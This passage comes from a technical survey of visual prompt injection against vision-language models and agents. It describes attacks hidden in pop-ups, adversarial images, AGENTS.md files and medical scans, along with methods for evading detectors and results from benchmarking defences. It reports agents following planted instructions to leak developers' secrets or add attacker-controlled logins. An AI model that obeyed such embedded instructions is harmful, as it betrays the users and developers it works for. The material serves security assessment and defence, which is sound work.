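The gap between how many of the attacker's tasks an agent attempts and how many it completes varies widely. On BBC News, a browser-use agent running on GPT-4o attempted 94.7% of the tasks but completed only 49.1%. On email, the computer-use version of Sonnet 3.7 completed nearly every task it attempted. An unfinished task can still do damage. If the attacker wants an agent to upload a private file and delete the original, an agent that only uploads the file counts as unsuccessful, even though the file has leaked.

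The setting had a strong effect on the computer-use agents. They rarely followed instructions in pop-ups on BBC News, where the user had only asked for a summary of the day's news and pop-ups look out of place. Sonnet 3.5 explicitly recognised the attack in about two thirds of cases there. On email, neither version recognised it in more than 16% of cases. It made no consistent difference whether the planted message appeared first or last in the inbox.

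All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates don't describe current agents. The researchers also made sure that the machine held the files the attacker wanted and that nobody was supervising the agent. The rates therefore estimate only the last part of an attack, after an unattended agent with access to valuable data has opened the attacker's content.

### An attacker who controls one picture

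VPI-Bench uses text that people would notice if they were watching. In *MIRAGE*, Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied a subtler attack, in which a merchant or advertiser controls a single picture on an otherwise trustworthy page. The picture was about 300 × 300 pixels, or roughly a tenth of a 1280 × 720 screen. The attacker could not change the site's own buttons, the page's code or the agent's instructions.

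Their method has an image generator slightly redraw an ordinary image and adds faint noise to the darkest 30% of its pixels. At each step, it uses the weights of the agent's model to find changes that make the attacker's chosen action more likely. According to the researchers, the attack works because the picture draws most of the model's attention away from the rest of the page.

The study tested two agents, SeeAct and OpenClaw, on 163 tasks using saved screenshots of real websites. SeeAct first describes its next action in words and then selects the matching element on the page. Across four open models, the description matched the attacker's choice in 95.0 to 98.3% of trials, and SeeAct selected the matching element in 70.2 to 97.2%. OpenClaw works in a single stage and did what the attacker wanted in 98.5% of trials.

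Success rates for other attacks fell far more between the two stages. With the model Phi-4, the researchers' reconstruction of an earlier attack, WebInject, got SeeAct to describe the attacker's chosen action in 81.6% of trials but to select it in only 17.2%. A study that measured only the descriptions would have overstated the attack's success rate nearly fivefold.

Even the second stage only determines what gets clicked, and most of what an attacker would gain comes after the click. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants to add the series *The Wire* to a watchlist, and the attacker wants a click on "See All Where To Watch" in an advert. That click would waste the user's time and perhaps earn someone an advertising fee. On a site with one-click purchasing, a similar wrong click could spend the user's money. An assessor therefore has to trace what could follow the click on the actual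 site. The same applies to the *MissClick* results described earlier, which also concern the choice of a point on the screen.

The high rates in MIRAGE depend on favourable conditions for the attacker. The attacker needs the weights of the exact model that the agent runs on, and the researchers leave attacks on closed models to future work. The previous section covers whether such images transfer. Each picture took about an hour to make. As the paper describes it, the method also uses the rest of the screenshot and the agent's prompt, which a real advertiser would have to guess. An advertiser without these advantages could write a command in the same space. On SeeAct, that produced the chosen click in at most 27% of trials, depending on the model and the wording, and on OpenClaw it worked in up to 44%.

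The evidence that people would overlook the picture is also limited. Thirty volunteers each saw ten pairs of screenshots, with one from MIRAGE and one from a rival attack in each pair, and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons, according to the paper's table (the text says 8, which is only the highest count against a single rival). Most of the rivals were openly visible text or pop-ups, so the result shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than these, but it doesn't show that a user would trust the picture on its own.

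### Coding assistants that read images

Coding assistants can do more damage than most browser agents, because they often work on machines that hold passwords and can change software that other people will run. The possible damage depends on the assistant's role. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* distinguishes agents that sort incoming bug reports, agents that review proposed changes, and agents that write code. An injected instruction might only make a sorting agent mislabel a report, but it could make a code-writing agent alter the program.

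In July 2026, two reports described attacks that used images against such assistants. The first, Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), is a security vendor's account of work by an academic team, the ASSET Research Group. The attacker proposes a change to a software project that includes an image containing written instructions and a file named AGENTS.md. Coding agents read this file for the project's conventions, and here it refers them to the image. A human reviewer may well read the code and never open the image. Later, when a developer gives the agent an ordinary task, the agent reads the image, collects secrets such as passwords from the developer's files, and writes them into the code in disguised form.

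The result depended heavily on the harness, the program around the model that decides which files to load, which conventions to trust and what to block. In Cursor and Google's Antigravity, Claude Sonnet followed the instructions and recorded the secrets. In Claude Code, the same model read the same instructions and refused, as did every other model the team tried there. The team concluded that the harness mattered more than the model, so a test of the model alone could have missed the weakness in Cursor or wrongly suggested one in Claude Code.

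However, that finding covers only one attack, and Malwarebytes does not report the number of trials. Other attacks may get past the same harness. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes an attack without images on agents such as Claude Code. A project's setup instructions look normal, but one step downloads and runs a hidden command that gives the attacker control of the developer's machine.

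Ghostcommit also causes harm only if someone accepts the attacker's change, a developer runs a susceptible agent on the project with secrets in reach, and the resulting code ends up where the attacker can read it. The demonstration covers the second of these steps. On a public project the last step may happen automatically, but if the code is private to a company, the attacker would need some other way to get access to it.

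The second report is harder to evaluate. According to IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), the security company DeepKeep hid instructions in images in public code repositories, for example as white text on a white background. DeepKeep calls the technique InkJect and claims that it works on GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one test, a developer asked for a simple information page, and the model also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use.

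DeepKeep says that success rates varied between models, but the article doesn't give them. It also doesn't name the coding tools, which matters given the Ghostcommit result. The company claims that its images got past models that refuse the same attack when it is written as text. That is plausible, but DeepKeep sells protection against such attacks and the article gives no figures for this claim. The example is best treated only as evidence that the attack can work. Whether the attack would lead to a break-in depends on whether the developer reads the new code before publishing it, since a login system is hard to miss in a change that should contain one page.

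### Medical images

In the cases so far, the harm came from actions the model could take, but in medicine a wrong answer alone can cause harm. Clusmann and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, hid instructions in medical images to make models overlook visible lesions (areas of abnormal tissue that may be cancer). They ran 594 attacks on four general-purpose models: Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Reka Core. All four were susceptible, including to instructions that a person would not easily notice.

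Technically, this is much the same weakness as in the experiments of Nagaraja and colleagues, where planted text made a model print a fixed string. It can cause harm even if the model has no tools, stored data or permission to act. If a doctor believes the answer, a patient with cancer may go untreated, and the mistake may go unnoticed for months.

The study doesn't show how often that would happen. It tested models directly, not a hospital's software, and the models are now old. It didn't test how an attacker would get an altered scan into a patient's record, which would normally take an insider or a break-in. It also didn't test whether seeing the model's answer would make radiologists miss a lesion they would otherwise have found, or whether any patient's treatment would change.

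Those gaps matter because hospitals could use the same model in different ways. If a radiologist reads every scan first and the model only gives a second opinion, an attack that makes the model falsely answer "no lesion" removes a check but leaves the radiologist's own finding in place. If the model decides which scans a radiologist reads first, the altered scan could be read last. If the model drafts the report and a busy doctor signs it, the false answer could go into the patient's record.

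## How likely is an attack in practice?

Researchers and security firms staged all the image attacks described so far. Their experiments show that such attacks are feasible, but not how often anyone tries them. The evidence on frequency comes from incident databases, searches of the web and reports by security firms, and almost all of it concerns attacks that use text rather than images.

### The OWASP ranking

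The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of the most serious software risks, released a new Top 10 for applications built on language models in early August (OWASP, 2026). Prompt injection ranked first, as it did in both earlier editions, and the entry now covers instructions hidden in images and audio. But OWASP acknowledges that prompt injection would not have made the list based on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

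The 2026 OWASP LLM Top 10 was the first edition to compare expert opinion with incident data. Invicti, a security vendor, describes the method in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. OWASP gave the expert vote three quarters of the weight and the incidents one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, another vendor, a quarter is enough to move an entry up or down a tier when expert opinion and the incident data differ widely, but not enough for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

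Prompt injection came first in the vote and 12th in the incident data, as RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) reports. OWASP probably didn't just average the two ranks, since that would give prompt injection

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 12 = 3.75$$

Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti describes it as the only entry for which the vote and the incidents fully matched. If it was second in both, its average rank would be 2, which would have placed it above prompt injection. The final order must therefore depend on scores rather than ranks, or on some further judgement.

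The vote is also weaker evidence than it may seem. RockCyber reports that roughly 29 practitioners took the survey. Invicti mentions hundreds, but that may be the number of people who contributed to the document. Cohen's kappa for agreement between the two rankings was 0.20 (90% confidence interval −0.16 to 0.57), so the data are compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to moderate agreement.

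OWASP attributes the low incident count to security teams working hard to stop injections, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few attackers tried. RockCyber instead attributes it to a mismatch with the databases, whose entries typically describe a flaw in a particular version of a product. Prompt injection often has no version number, no patch and no vendor who accepts that there is a flaw.

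A more basic problem with treating these data as a count of attacks is that three of the four databases (CVE, GitHub Security Advisories and OSV) mainly list software flaws. A reported flaw adds one entry whether it has been exploited a thousand times or never. The ranking shows that practitioners take prompt injection seriously, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

### Hidden instructions on the web

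Web searches come closer to giving a rate. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 archive of the public web for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". After a partly manual review to remove tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, they found 9,676 pages with injections, or about one in 124,000.

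Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. The table shows their apparent purposes, and one injection can have several.

| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
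| Override the model's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Only a minority of these injections are attempts to steal from anyone. Site operators planted about 81% of those in the web archive on their own sites, often to interfere with crawlers that copy their content. People posting on platforms, such as in job adverts or marketplace listings, planted 18%, and ordinary users planted 2% in comments. These two groups are closest to the attacker in most image scenarios, who has to get a picture onto somebody else's site.

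Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections work by giving 13 models 100 of the affected pages, each in four formats, and asking for a summary. The two closed models followed the planted instruction in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%), and the small open models did so in 4.2% of theirs. GPT-5's browser agent completed at least half of the attacker's tasks on every VPI-Bench platform. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but the quality of the attacks probably explains part of the gap. The most common injection on the web tells the model to return random numbers, whereas VPI-Bench uses instructions written for agents with the tools to carry them out. The 0.6% rate therefore mostly reflects how crude current injections are, and a skilled attacker would probably do better.

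Google searched several versions of the same archive and also found little sophistication in the injections. Its examples include pranks, attempts to promote a business and a page that feeds AI visitors an endless stream of text. A few injections were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but many of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

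However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year. Google doesn't give the number itself, so the growth may be from a very small base.

Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the 10,000 most popular sites, where people spend much of their time, so these searches can overstate how often users encounter injections. They can also understate it, because the archive leaves out most social media and anything behind a login, and a site can show a malicious page only to AI agents and a harmless one to the archive's crawler.

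### Email attacks, and the missing image cases

*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a campaign that the security company Barracuda described on 7 October. The sample email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment that would lead to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might present it as urgent and get them to open it.

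Barracuda's other examples include an invoice email with instructions for the assistant to list a change of payment details as a priority, and a CV with instructions for a screening tool to rate the candidate 10 out of 10. Mascellino mentions no confirmed losses, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

The four hiding methods that Barracuda lists as common all hide text: comments in the email's code, invisible styling, encoded text and zero-width characters. The injections in the two web studies were also text. One of the 15,387 was in an image element, but it was in the page's code rather than in the picture. The image injections described in earlier sections, including the calendar theft, Ghostcommit and InkJect, were demonstrations. They show only that such attacks are feasible, while all the cases from real attackers described here used text. This distinction matters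 for severity scores that adjust for exploit maturity.

Image attacks on products may have gone unnoticed. Both web studies searched for strings of text, so they would have missed words drawn into a picture, as well as pixel noise, which contains no words. Finding such attacks would require running text recognition on the images, or feeding them to a model and looking for odd behaviour.

### Would a real attacker bother with an image?

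Sceptics have long argued that real attackers have easier options than optimised perturbations. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that researchers had studied tiny pixel changes without showing which attackers would need them. For example, many researchers worried about subtle changes to stop signs that would fool a self-driving car, but a vandal could knock the sign over instead.

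Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) made a similar case in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, using examples from industry. Phishing pages evaded an image-based detector with simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. They concluded that researchers should take an attacker's costs into account.

For a VLM, the cheaper alternative is usually plain text. Suppose an attacker reaches $N$ sessions and gains $V$ from each success. An optimised image is worth the trouble only if the extra successes pay for the extra cost:

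$$N\,(p_{\text{image}} - p_{\text{text}})\,V > C_{\text{image}} - C_{\text{text}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success per session and $C$ is the total cost of each method. In an invented example, the image raises the success rate from 0.5% to 1% over 10,000 sessions and costs $1,000 more than text. It brings 50 extra successes, so each must earn more than $20 for the image to be worth using. If text works just as well, the image is never worth the extra cost. If a filter stops all the text attacks, the image brings 100 extra successes and the threshold falls to $10. Better defences against text could therefore make images more attractive to attackers.

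Computing power is now a small obstacle for attackers (even a MIRAGE picture took only about an hour). The skill required and the risk that the image fails to transfer probably matter more. Google expects injection attacks in general to take fewer resources as attackers automate their work with AI agents, and to bring larger gains as agents become able to do more.

The sceptical argument is much weaker for typographic attacks, because they take almost no effort. If criminals start using image injection, they will probably try typographic attacks first.

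The main argument for optimised perturbations is that their invisibility helps an attacker when people trust a model's reading of an image. The attack in the authority-laundering study exploits this trust. Visible instructions in a photograph could make people doubt the model's answer or alert a moderator to the attack.

This reply is right in principle, but many of the obvious attacks have an easier alternative. Instead of disguising a cheap watch as a Rolex, as in that study's shopping test, a dishonest seller could post a photograph of a real Rolex. Someone who wants to undress a woman in a photograph could download an open image generator that has no filter. Optimised noise makes most sense when the attacker needs a particular picture to stay recognisable, has to get it past a particular company's model, and can't achieve the same result with text. For example, a scammer may need an advert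 that customers can read but the platform's automated check misclassifies. Such cases exist, but they are a small part of what attackers could do with images.

### Why attacks might go uncounted

A successful injection leaves few signs. RockCyber points out that monitoring systems check for errors, retries and malformed output, whereas a model that has followed a planted instruction usually produces a fluent and confident answer. If an attack instead makes the model misperceive the image, even a careful user might take the wrong answer for an ordinary mistake.

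Investigators can tell the difference only if someone has kept the image. OWASP's *Input threats*, a guide to attacks through a model's input, advises operators to log inputs and outputs so that they can reconstruct an incident. For a VLM, a log of the text alone would show an ordinary question and a wrong answer. If the system saves only a thumbnail, or saves the original but not the shrunken version the model received, the stored copy may not show the attack. Images also take up far more storage than text and may be private, which gives operators reasons to delete them.

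A company that does discover an attack may not have to tell anyone. Data-protection laws such as the EU's require reports of many leaks of personal data, but there is no general duty to report that a picture made an assistant give a wrong answer or click the wrong button. There are commercial reasons to keep quiet as well. (Security vendors have the opposite incentive, so the cases that do become public may be unusually dramatic.)

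There is no good data on how many image attacks victims notice or report. Suppose, as a guess, that they notice 10% of attacks and report 20% of those, so that 2% become public. Ten public cases would then suggest about 500 attacks. Even if a complete search found no public cases, the expected number of public cases could still be as high as about 3, which corresponds to about 150 attacks.

### A worked estimate

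Without incident data, an assessor can still put assumed values into the chain of probabilities from the first section. Consider a browser agent whose users meet a planted image in 10,000 sessions a year. Assume that half of the images survive preprocessing, the model obeys 20% of those, and 10% of the resulting actions go ahead without a person or a safeguard blocking them. Then the number of completed attacks is

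$$10{,}000 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 100$$

or 1% of the sessions.

Doubling any of the four inputs doubles the result, so the most important input is the one with the widest range of plausible values. The table shows how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay at the values above.

| Input | Assumed value | Plausible range | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions that meet a planted image | 10,000 | 80 to 1,000,000 | 0.8 to 10,000 |
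| Share of images that survive preprocessing | 50% | 25% to 100% | 50 to 200 |
| Share of surviving images that the model obeys | 20% | 0.6% to 50% | 3 to 250 |
| Share of resulting actions that go unblocked | 10% | 1% to 100% | 10 to 1,000 |

The ranges are judgements, some of them based on data. The 0.6% is the rate at which closed models followed text found on the web, and the 50% is roughly the rate GPT-5's browser agent reached on VPI-Bench's emails. An agent that never asks for approval and has no other safeguards would let through 100% of the actions.

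The number of sessions is by far the most uncertain factor. If an agent opens a billion pages a year, and planted images are as common as the planted text that Khodayari and colleagues found, it will encounter about 8,000 of them. If they are a hundredth as common, it will encounter about 80. Most of the planted text was not malicious, so even 80 may be too high for images designed to steal something. But one malicious image in an advert on a major site could reach a million sessions.

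The attacks could also be spread very unevenly around the average of 100. Suppose the same image appears in all 10,000 sessions and works either every time or never. Under the assumed probabilities, there is a 10% chance that it survives preprocessing and the model obeys it, which would lead to about 1,000 completed attacks, and a 90% chance that there are none. A product could therefore have no incidents for years and then about 1,000 within days.

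The largest uncertainty is how many planted images exist. A deployer can test how its own product shrinks images, how often the model obeys instructions in them and which actions need approval, but more laboratory testing would do little to reduce this uncertainty. A provider could start to estimate the number by running text recognition on a sample of the images its agents open. This would miss pixel noise but catch many of the typographic attacks that criminals are most likely to try first.

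## How much do the available mitigations reduce the risk?

How much a mitigation reduces the risk depends heavily on whether the attacker knows about it. In a benchmark from November 2026, a detector called SnapGuard cut the success rate of attacks on a browser agent from 89% to 16%. When the attacker could study the detector and revise the attack, the rate was 81%.

A defence can act at several points in the chain of probabilities from the first section. Preprocessing can disrupt an attack before it reaches the model, and detection can block the image. Robustness training makes the model less likely to misinterpret the image or follow the attacker's instructions. Containment limits what the product does if the attack still succeeds.

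### Preprocessing

A product can compress or blur images before the model receives them. JPEG compression rounds off fine detail, so it can erase pixel noise that depends on exact values. It does little against planted text, because it has to leave legitimate text, such as that on invoices and road signs, readable. In the Cisco tests described earlier, heavy blur made typographic attacks less successful on every model, but it would also make small print unreadable.

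An attacker who knows about the processing can include it in the optimisation. If $T_r$ is the preprocessing step and $r$ its random settings, the attacker solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_r\Big[L\big(F(T_r(X+\delta)),\, Y_{\text{target}}\big)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

by averaging the gradient over several random draws of $r$. Some steps, such as the rounding in JPEG, have no useful gradient. The attacker then runs the real step forwards but calculates the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe both techniques. Many transfer attacks already distort the image at random during optimisation, so some of them may survive compression even if the attacker never planned for it.

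Size limits work better against the image-scaling attack, because the hidden text appears only when the product shrinks the image, and a product that accepts only images small enough to use unchanged never shrinks them. Alternatively, the product can show users a preview of exactly what the model receives. That helps only if somebody looks at the preview, and it doesn't expose attacks that use faint noise, because those images look normal.

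### Detection

The simplest detector runs text recognition on the image and checks the result for suspicious instructions. It has to read the same version of the image as the model, or it will miss text that appears only when the image is shrunk. Even then, it does nothing against misperception. For example, the image of the acne drug that five models mistook for a prenatal supplement contained no planted text.

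Text recognition also misses instructions that use no text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes picture puzzles that models turn into code. Images of a printer, a waving person and a globe became a program that prints "Hello, World", and other puzzles led to commands that read or delete a file. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so these examples show only that such attacks are possible.

A guard model is a second model that inspects the image or the whole page. Anthropic, for example, uses classifiers that look for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive interface elements. But a guard that processes images can also misclassify them, as happened when altered photographs got past the safety checks of image generators. If the guard's encoder is similar to the main model's, the same image may fool both.

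A filter can also check the model's answer instead of the image. This helps against jailbreaks, because the filter can detect dangerous content in the answer regardless of what the image looked like. It helps much less against misperception, because a false answer such as "this mushroom is edible" looks ordinary when checked without the image.

### Robustness

Adversarial training exposes an encoder to altered images during training so that it learns to ignore the alterations. The two best-known methods for CLIP are TeCoA, which trains the encoder to match altered pictures with their correct captions, and FARE, which needs no captions. FARE starts from the original encoder $E_0$ and trains a new encoder $E$ to solve

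$$\min_{E}\; \sum_{x}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\| E(x+\delta) - E_0(x) \big\|_2^2$$

The inner part of the training finds the most damaging image change within the perturbation budget, and the outer part adjusts the encoder until that change has little effect. The new encoder's features for clean images stay close to the original encoder's, so a developer can put it into an existing VLM without retraining the language model.

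Adversarially fine-tuning the vision encoder, as in FARE, directly addresses misperception, as well as injections and jailbreaks made of pixel noise. It usually reduces accuracy on clean images somewhat. FARE was trained at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255, so its robustness isn't assured at the 16/255 common in transfer studies. Attacks on CLIP-style models also keep improving. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed a whole stage from a standard attack and refined the rest, and the new attack transferred better and took about 36% as long to run.

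Adversarial training can't stop typographic attacks, because an encoder that represents images faithfully also represents any text planted in them. The usual defence against these attacks is instruction-hierarchy training, which teaches the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, then the user's, and to treat anything in a web page, file or image only as information. This makes the model less likely to obey injected instructions, but it has no effect on attacks that make it misperceive an image without giving it instructions.

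The hierarchy is also hard to apply when the planted text doesn't conflict with what the user wants. Visitors to real websites often have to click a button to confirm that they are human, and an agent that refused to do so would be stuck much of the time.

### Containment

Containment limits the damage an attack can do without having to recognise the attack. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. If an agent can't send email, no image can make it email the user's calendar to a stranger. Blocking outbound connections except to approved addresses prevents most data theft, though an agent could still delete files or do other local damage.

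Some of these controls now come from model developers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run and an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit. NVIDIA also recommends checking outputs before they trigger any action, along with monitoring, rate limits and a way to undo changes.

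Confirmation boxes only protect users who understand what they are approving. If an agent has mistaken a cheap watch for a Rolex and asks whether to buy the Rolex for $50, the user will probably say yes. In the medical example, there is no action to confirm, because the doctor just reads "no lesion". Frequent boxes also train people to click through them, so a product should save them for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse.

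### Why a static test overstates protection

A static test runs a fixed set of attacks, usually ones that existed before the defence did. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker knows how the defence works and builds attacks to get past it. The success rate in a static test is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve, and a defence can reduce it to zero without lowering the best attacker's success rate. For example, a filter that blocks any image containing the word "ignore" would stop every attack in a test set where all the attacks use that word, but an attacker could get past it by writing "disregard" instead.

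Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed when retested with adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined 13 defences from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which their developers had already put through some kind of adaptive test. They circumvented all 13 and found that most added no robustness. A common mistake in the original tests was to reuse an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

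*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested 13 published defences with attacks that were consistently simpler than those in the original papers. Complicated defences often had only one or two parts that mattered, and targeting those was enough. The paper also concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences. So even a good automated adaptive test gives only a lower bound on what a determined person could do. Anthropic similarly reports that human attackers outperform automated ones in its own testing.

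### Web agents against an adaptive attacker

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong et al., 2026) applies this idea to agents that browse the web. Its benchmark, AdaptiveVPI, shows an agent a pop-up on an imitation of one of ten websites, including Amazon, Airbnb and BBC News. The pop-up prompts the agent to prove it is human, sign in or grant a permission. It never mentions what the attacker wants, and the button's destination is in the page's code but not on the screen.

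The button starts a file download or opens a login or permission page. An attack succeeds (a "compromise") if the agent requests the file, types anything on the login page or grants the permission before the defence intervenes. Two agents each ran on 180 pages, three times per page. The computer-use agent receives only screenshots, while the browser-use agent also gets a list of the elements it can click. Both run on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model.

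The non-adaptive attacker uses fixed pop-ups. The adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights. The adaptive attacker uses a language model to rewrite the pop-up and adjust the background in response to feedback from the defence, with up to ten tries per page. The researchers then tested the chosen page in three new runs. The table shows compromise rates in per cent, with fixed pop-ups first and adapted ones second.

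| Defence | How it works | Browser-use agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 89.3 / not tested | 92.0 / not tested |
| WARD, 0.8 billion parameters | Guard model inspects the page | 88.7 / 95.4 | 92.0 / 96.3 |
| WARD, 2 billion parameters | The same, but larger | 87.0 / 92.0 | 91.5 / 96.1 |
| SnapGuard | Checks visual complexity and wording | 15.9 / 80.6 | 24.3 / 78.3 |
| Embedding-I | Classifies image features | 89.3 / 95.6 | 92.0 / 96.9 |
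| Embedding-T | Classifies the page's text | 89.3 / 94.3 | Not applicable |
| LLaVA prompt | Asks an older VLM to judge the page | 89.3 / 95.9 | 92.0 / 95.9 |
| DeAction | Checks each action against the user's task | 70.4 / 74.1 | 60.9 / 88.3 |
| VPI-Bench prompt | Warns the agent | 89.4 / 96.7 | 96.5 / 99.1 |
| Pop-ups prompt | Warns the agent | 91.9 / 94.8 | 98.7 / 99.3 |
| WASP prompt | Warns the agent | 93.7 / 97.4 | 97.2 / 98.7 |
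| ICD | Gives examples of cautious reasoning | 90.9 / 95.2 | 36.9 / 69.8 |

The adaptive attacks had an average success rate of about 92% on both agents, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, which averaged 81% and 78%. Adapting the attacks made a large difference only against SnapGuard and, on the computer-use agent, against DeAction and ICD.

The table slightly understates what the better defences achieve, because the researchers didn't run the adaptive attack on an undefended agent. The two embedding classifiers and the LLaVA prompt can serve as a rough substitute, since they raised no alarms on the fixed pages. Their adaptive rates average about 95% on the browser-use agent and 96% on the computer-use agent. Using those as baselines, the share of successful attacks that a defence removes is

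$$1 - \frac{p_{\text{with defence}}}{p_{\text{without defence}}}$$

| Defence and agent | Removed, fixed pop-ups | Removed, adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, browser-use | 82% | 15% |
| SnapGuard, computer-use | 74% | 19% |
| DeAction, browser-use | 21% | 22% |
| DeAction, computer-use | 34% | 8% |
| ICD, computer-use | 60% | 28% |

SnapGuard lost the most effectiveness against the adaptive attacker. Nearly all its alarms came from its check on the screenshot's complexity, which has little to do with what the pop-up asks for. The attacker could switch the background between dimmed and normal brightness, which probably helped it get past the check. DeAction lost no effectiveness on the browser-use agent, mainly because it often refused to grant permissions that the user's task didn't need.

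DeAction was the only detector that raised false alarms, though. On harmless pages, half of which had an ordinary cookie banner, it did so in 43 of 60 runs with the browser-use agent and 5 of 60 with the computer-use agent. The researchers did not measure how many ordinary tasks the agents still completed, or how much time and money the defences required.

They also retrained the larger WARD on their attack pages. This cut the compromise rate to zero on both agents, but the new version also flagged harmless pop-ups in 76.7% of cases on the browser-use agent and 38.9% on the computer-use agent, up from 1.1%. The starting compromise rates in that comparison came from the fixed pop-ups, so the zero also applies to a static attack, and the attacker had no chance to adapt to the retrained detector.

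The choice of test pages can affect a defense's measured effectiveness as much as the attacker's adaptation does. On VPI-Bench's pop-ups, which openly state the malicious task, both versions of WARD, SnapGuard and DeAction each reduced compromise of the browser-use agent from 35.1% to zero. But WARD let through about 88% of the disguised pop-ups even before the attacker adapted.

Some attacks stop partway even without a defence, so an incomplete attack doesn't always show that a defence worked. The undefended browser-use agent always reached the attacker's login or permission page, but in 15.3% of runs it did nothing there. The undefended computer-use agent completed every attack that reached this page. With SnapGuard, it still reached the page in 76.7% of runs but never interacted with it, so SnapGuard did stop those attacks.

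The high rates partly reflect how the researchers built the pages. Each background is a still picture of the website and each pop-up has just one button, so the agent can't ignore the pop-up and continue its task. It can only click, give up or try something like pressing a key. Typing any text into a login form also counts as compromise, even if the text isn't a real password.

Attack pages that had worked on Qwen also worked without further changes on two other open models, Gemma 4 and Muse Glimmer, in 84 to 95% of runs on average. An attacker who can't query a product's agent could therefore prepare the pages on a different agent. The benchmark includes no commercial models, so it doesn't show how they would respond to these pop-ups.

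### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, give much lower rates for prompt injection. The table shows results for three versions of Claude Opus. "Safeguards" means extra protection around the model, such as classifiers.

| Model | Type of test | Attempts | Model alone | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | Browser | 100 per environment | 8.0% | 7.6% (old), 1.4% (improved) |
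| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, mainly text | 200 | 0% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 5 (2026) | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 1 | 0.2% | |
| Opus 5 | Coding, tools and graphical interfaces | 15 | 2.0% | |
| Opus 5 | Browser | | 3.7% | 0% |

Anthropic ran the browser tests itself. The Opus 4.5 test used an adaptive attacker that tries and combines techniques known to work. The Opus 4.6 figures come from that model's system card, as reported by the news site VentureBeat. The company's mixed test of Opus 5 used a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios from the security firm Gray Swan. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes a rate of 20.0% after 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark, but the comparison comes from a competitor.

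The results for Opus 4.6 show why an assessor should separate screen-based tests from text-based ones. The model resisted every attack in the coding test but was vulnerable when operating a graphical interface. If the attacker's attempts had been independent, a 17.8% success rate per attempt would have made success almost certain within 200 attempts. The actual rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, which suggests that roughly a fifth of the cases were resistant to everything the attacker tried. The safeguards prevented only about 27% of the successes at 200 attempts.

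Even the screen-based tests don't measure image attacks alone. Browser agents usually read a page's text as well as its screenshot, and the Gray Swan rate combines three kinds of task. The 2.0% is therefore not the success rate of image injection alone.

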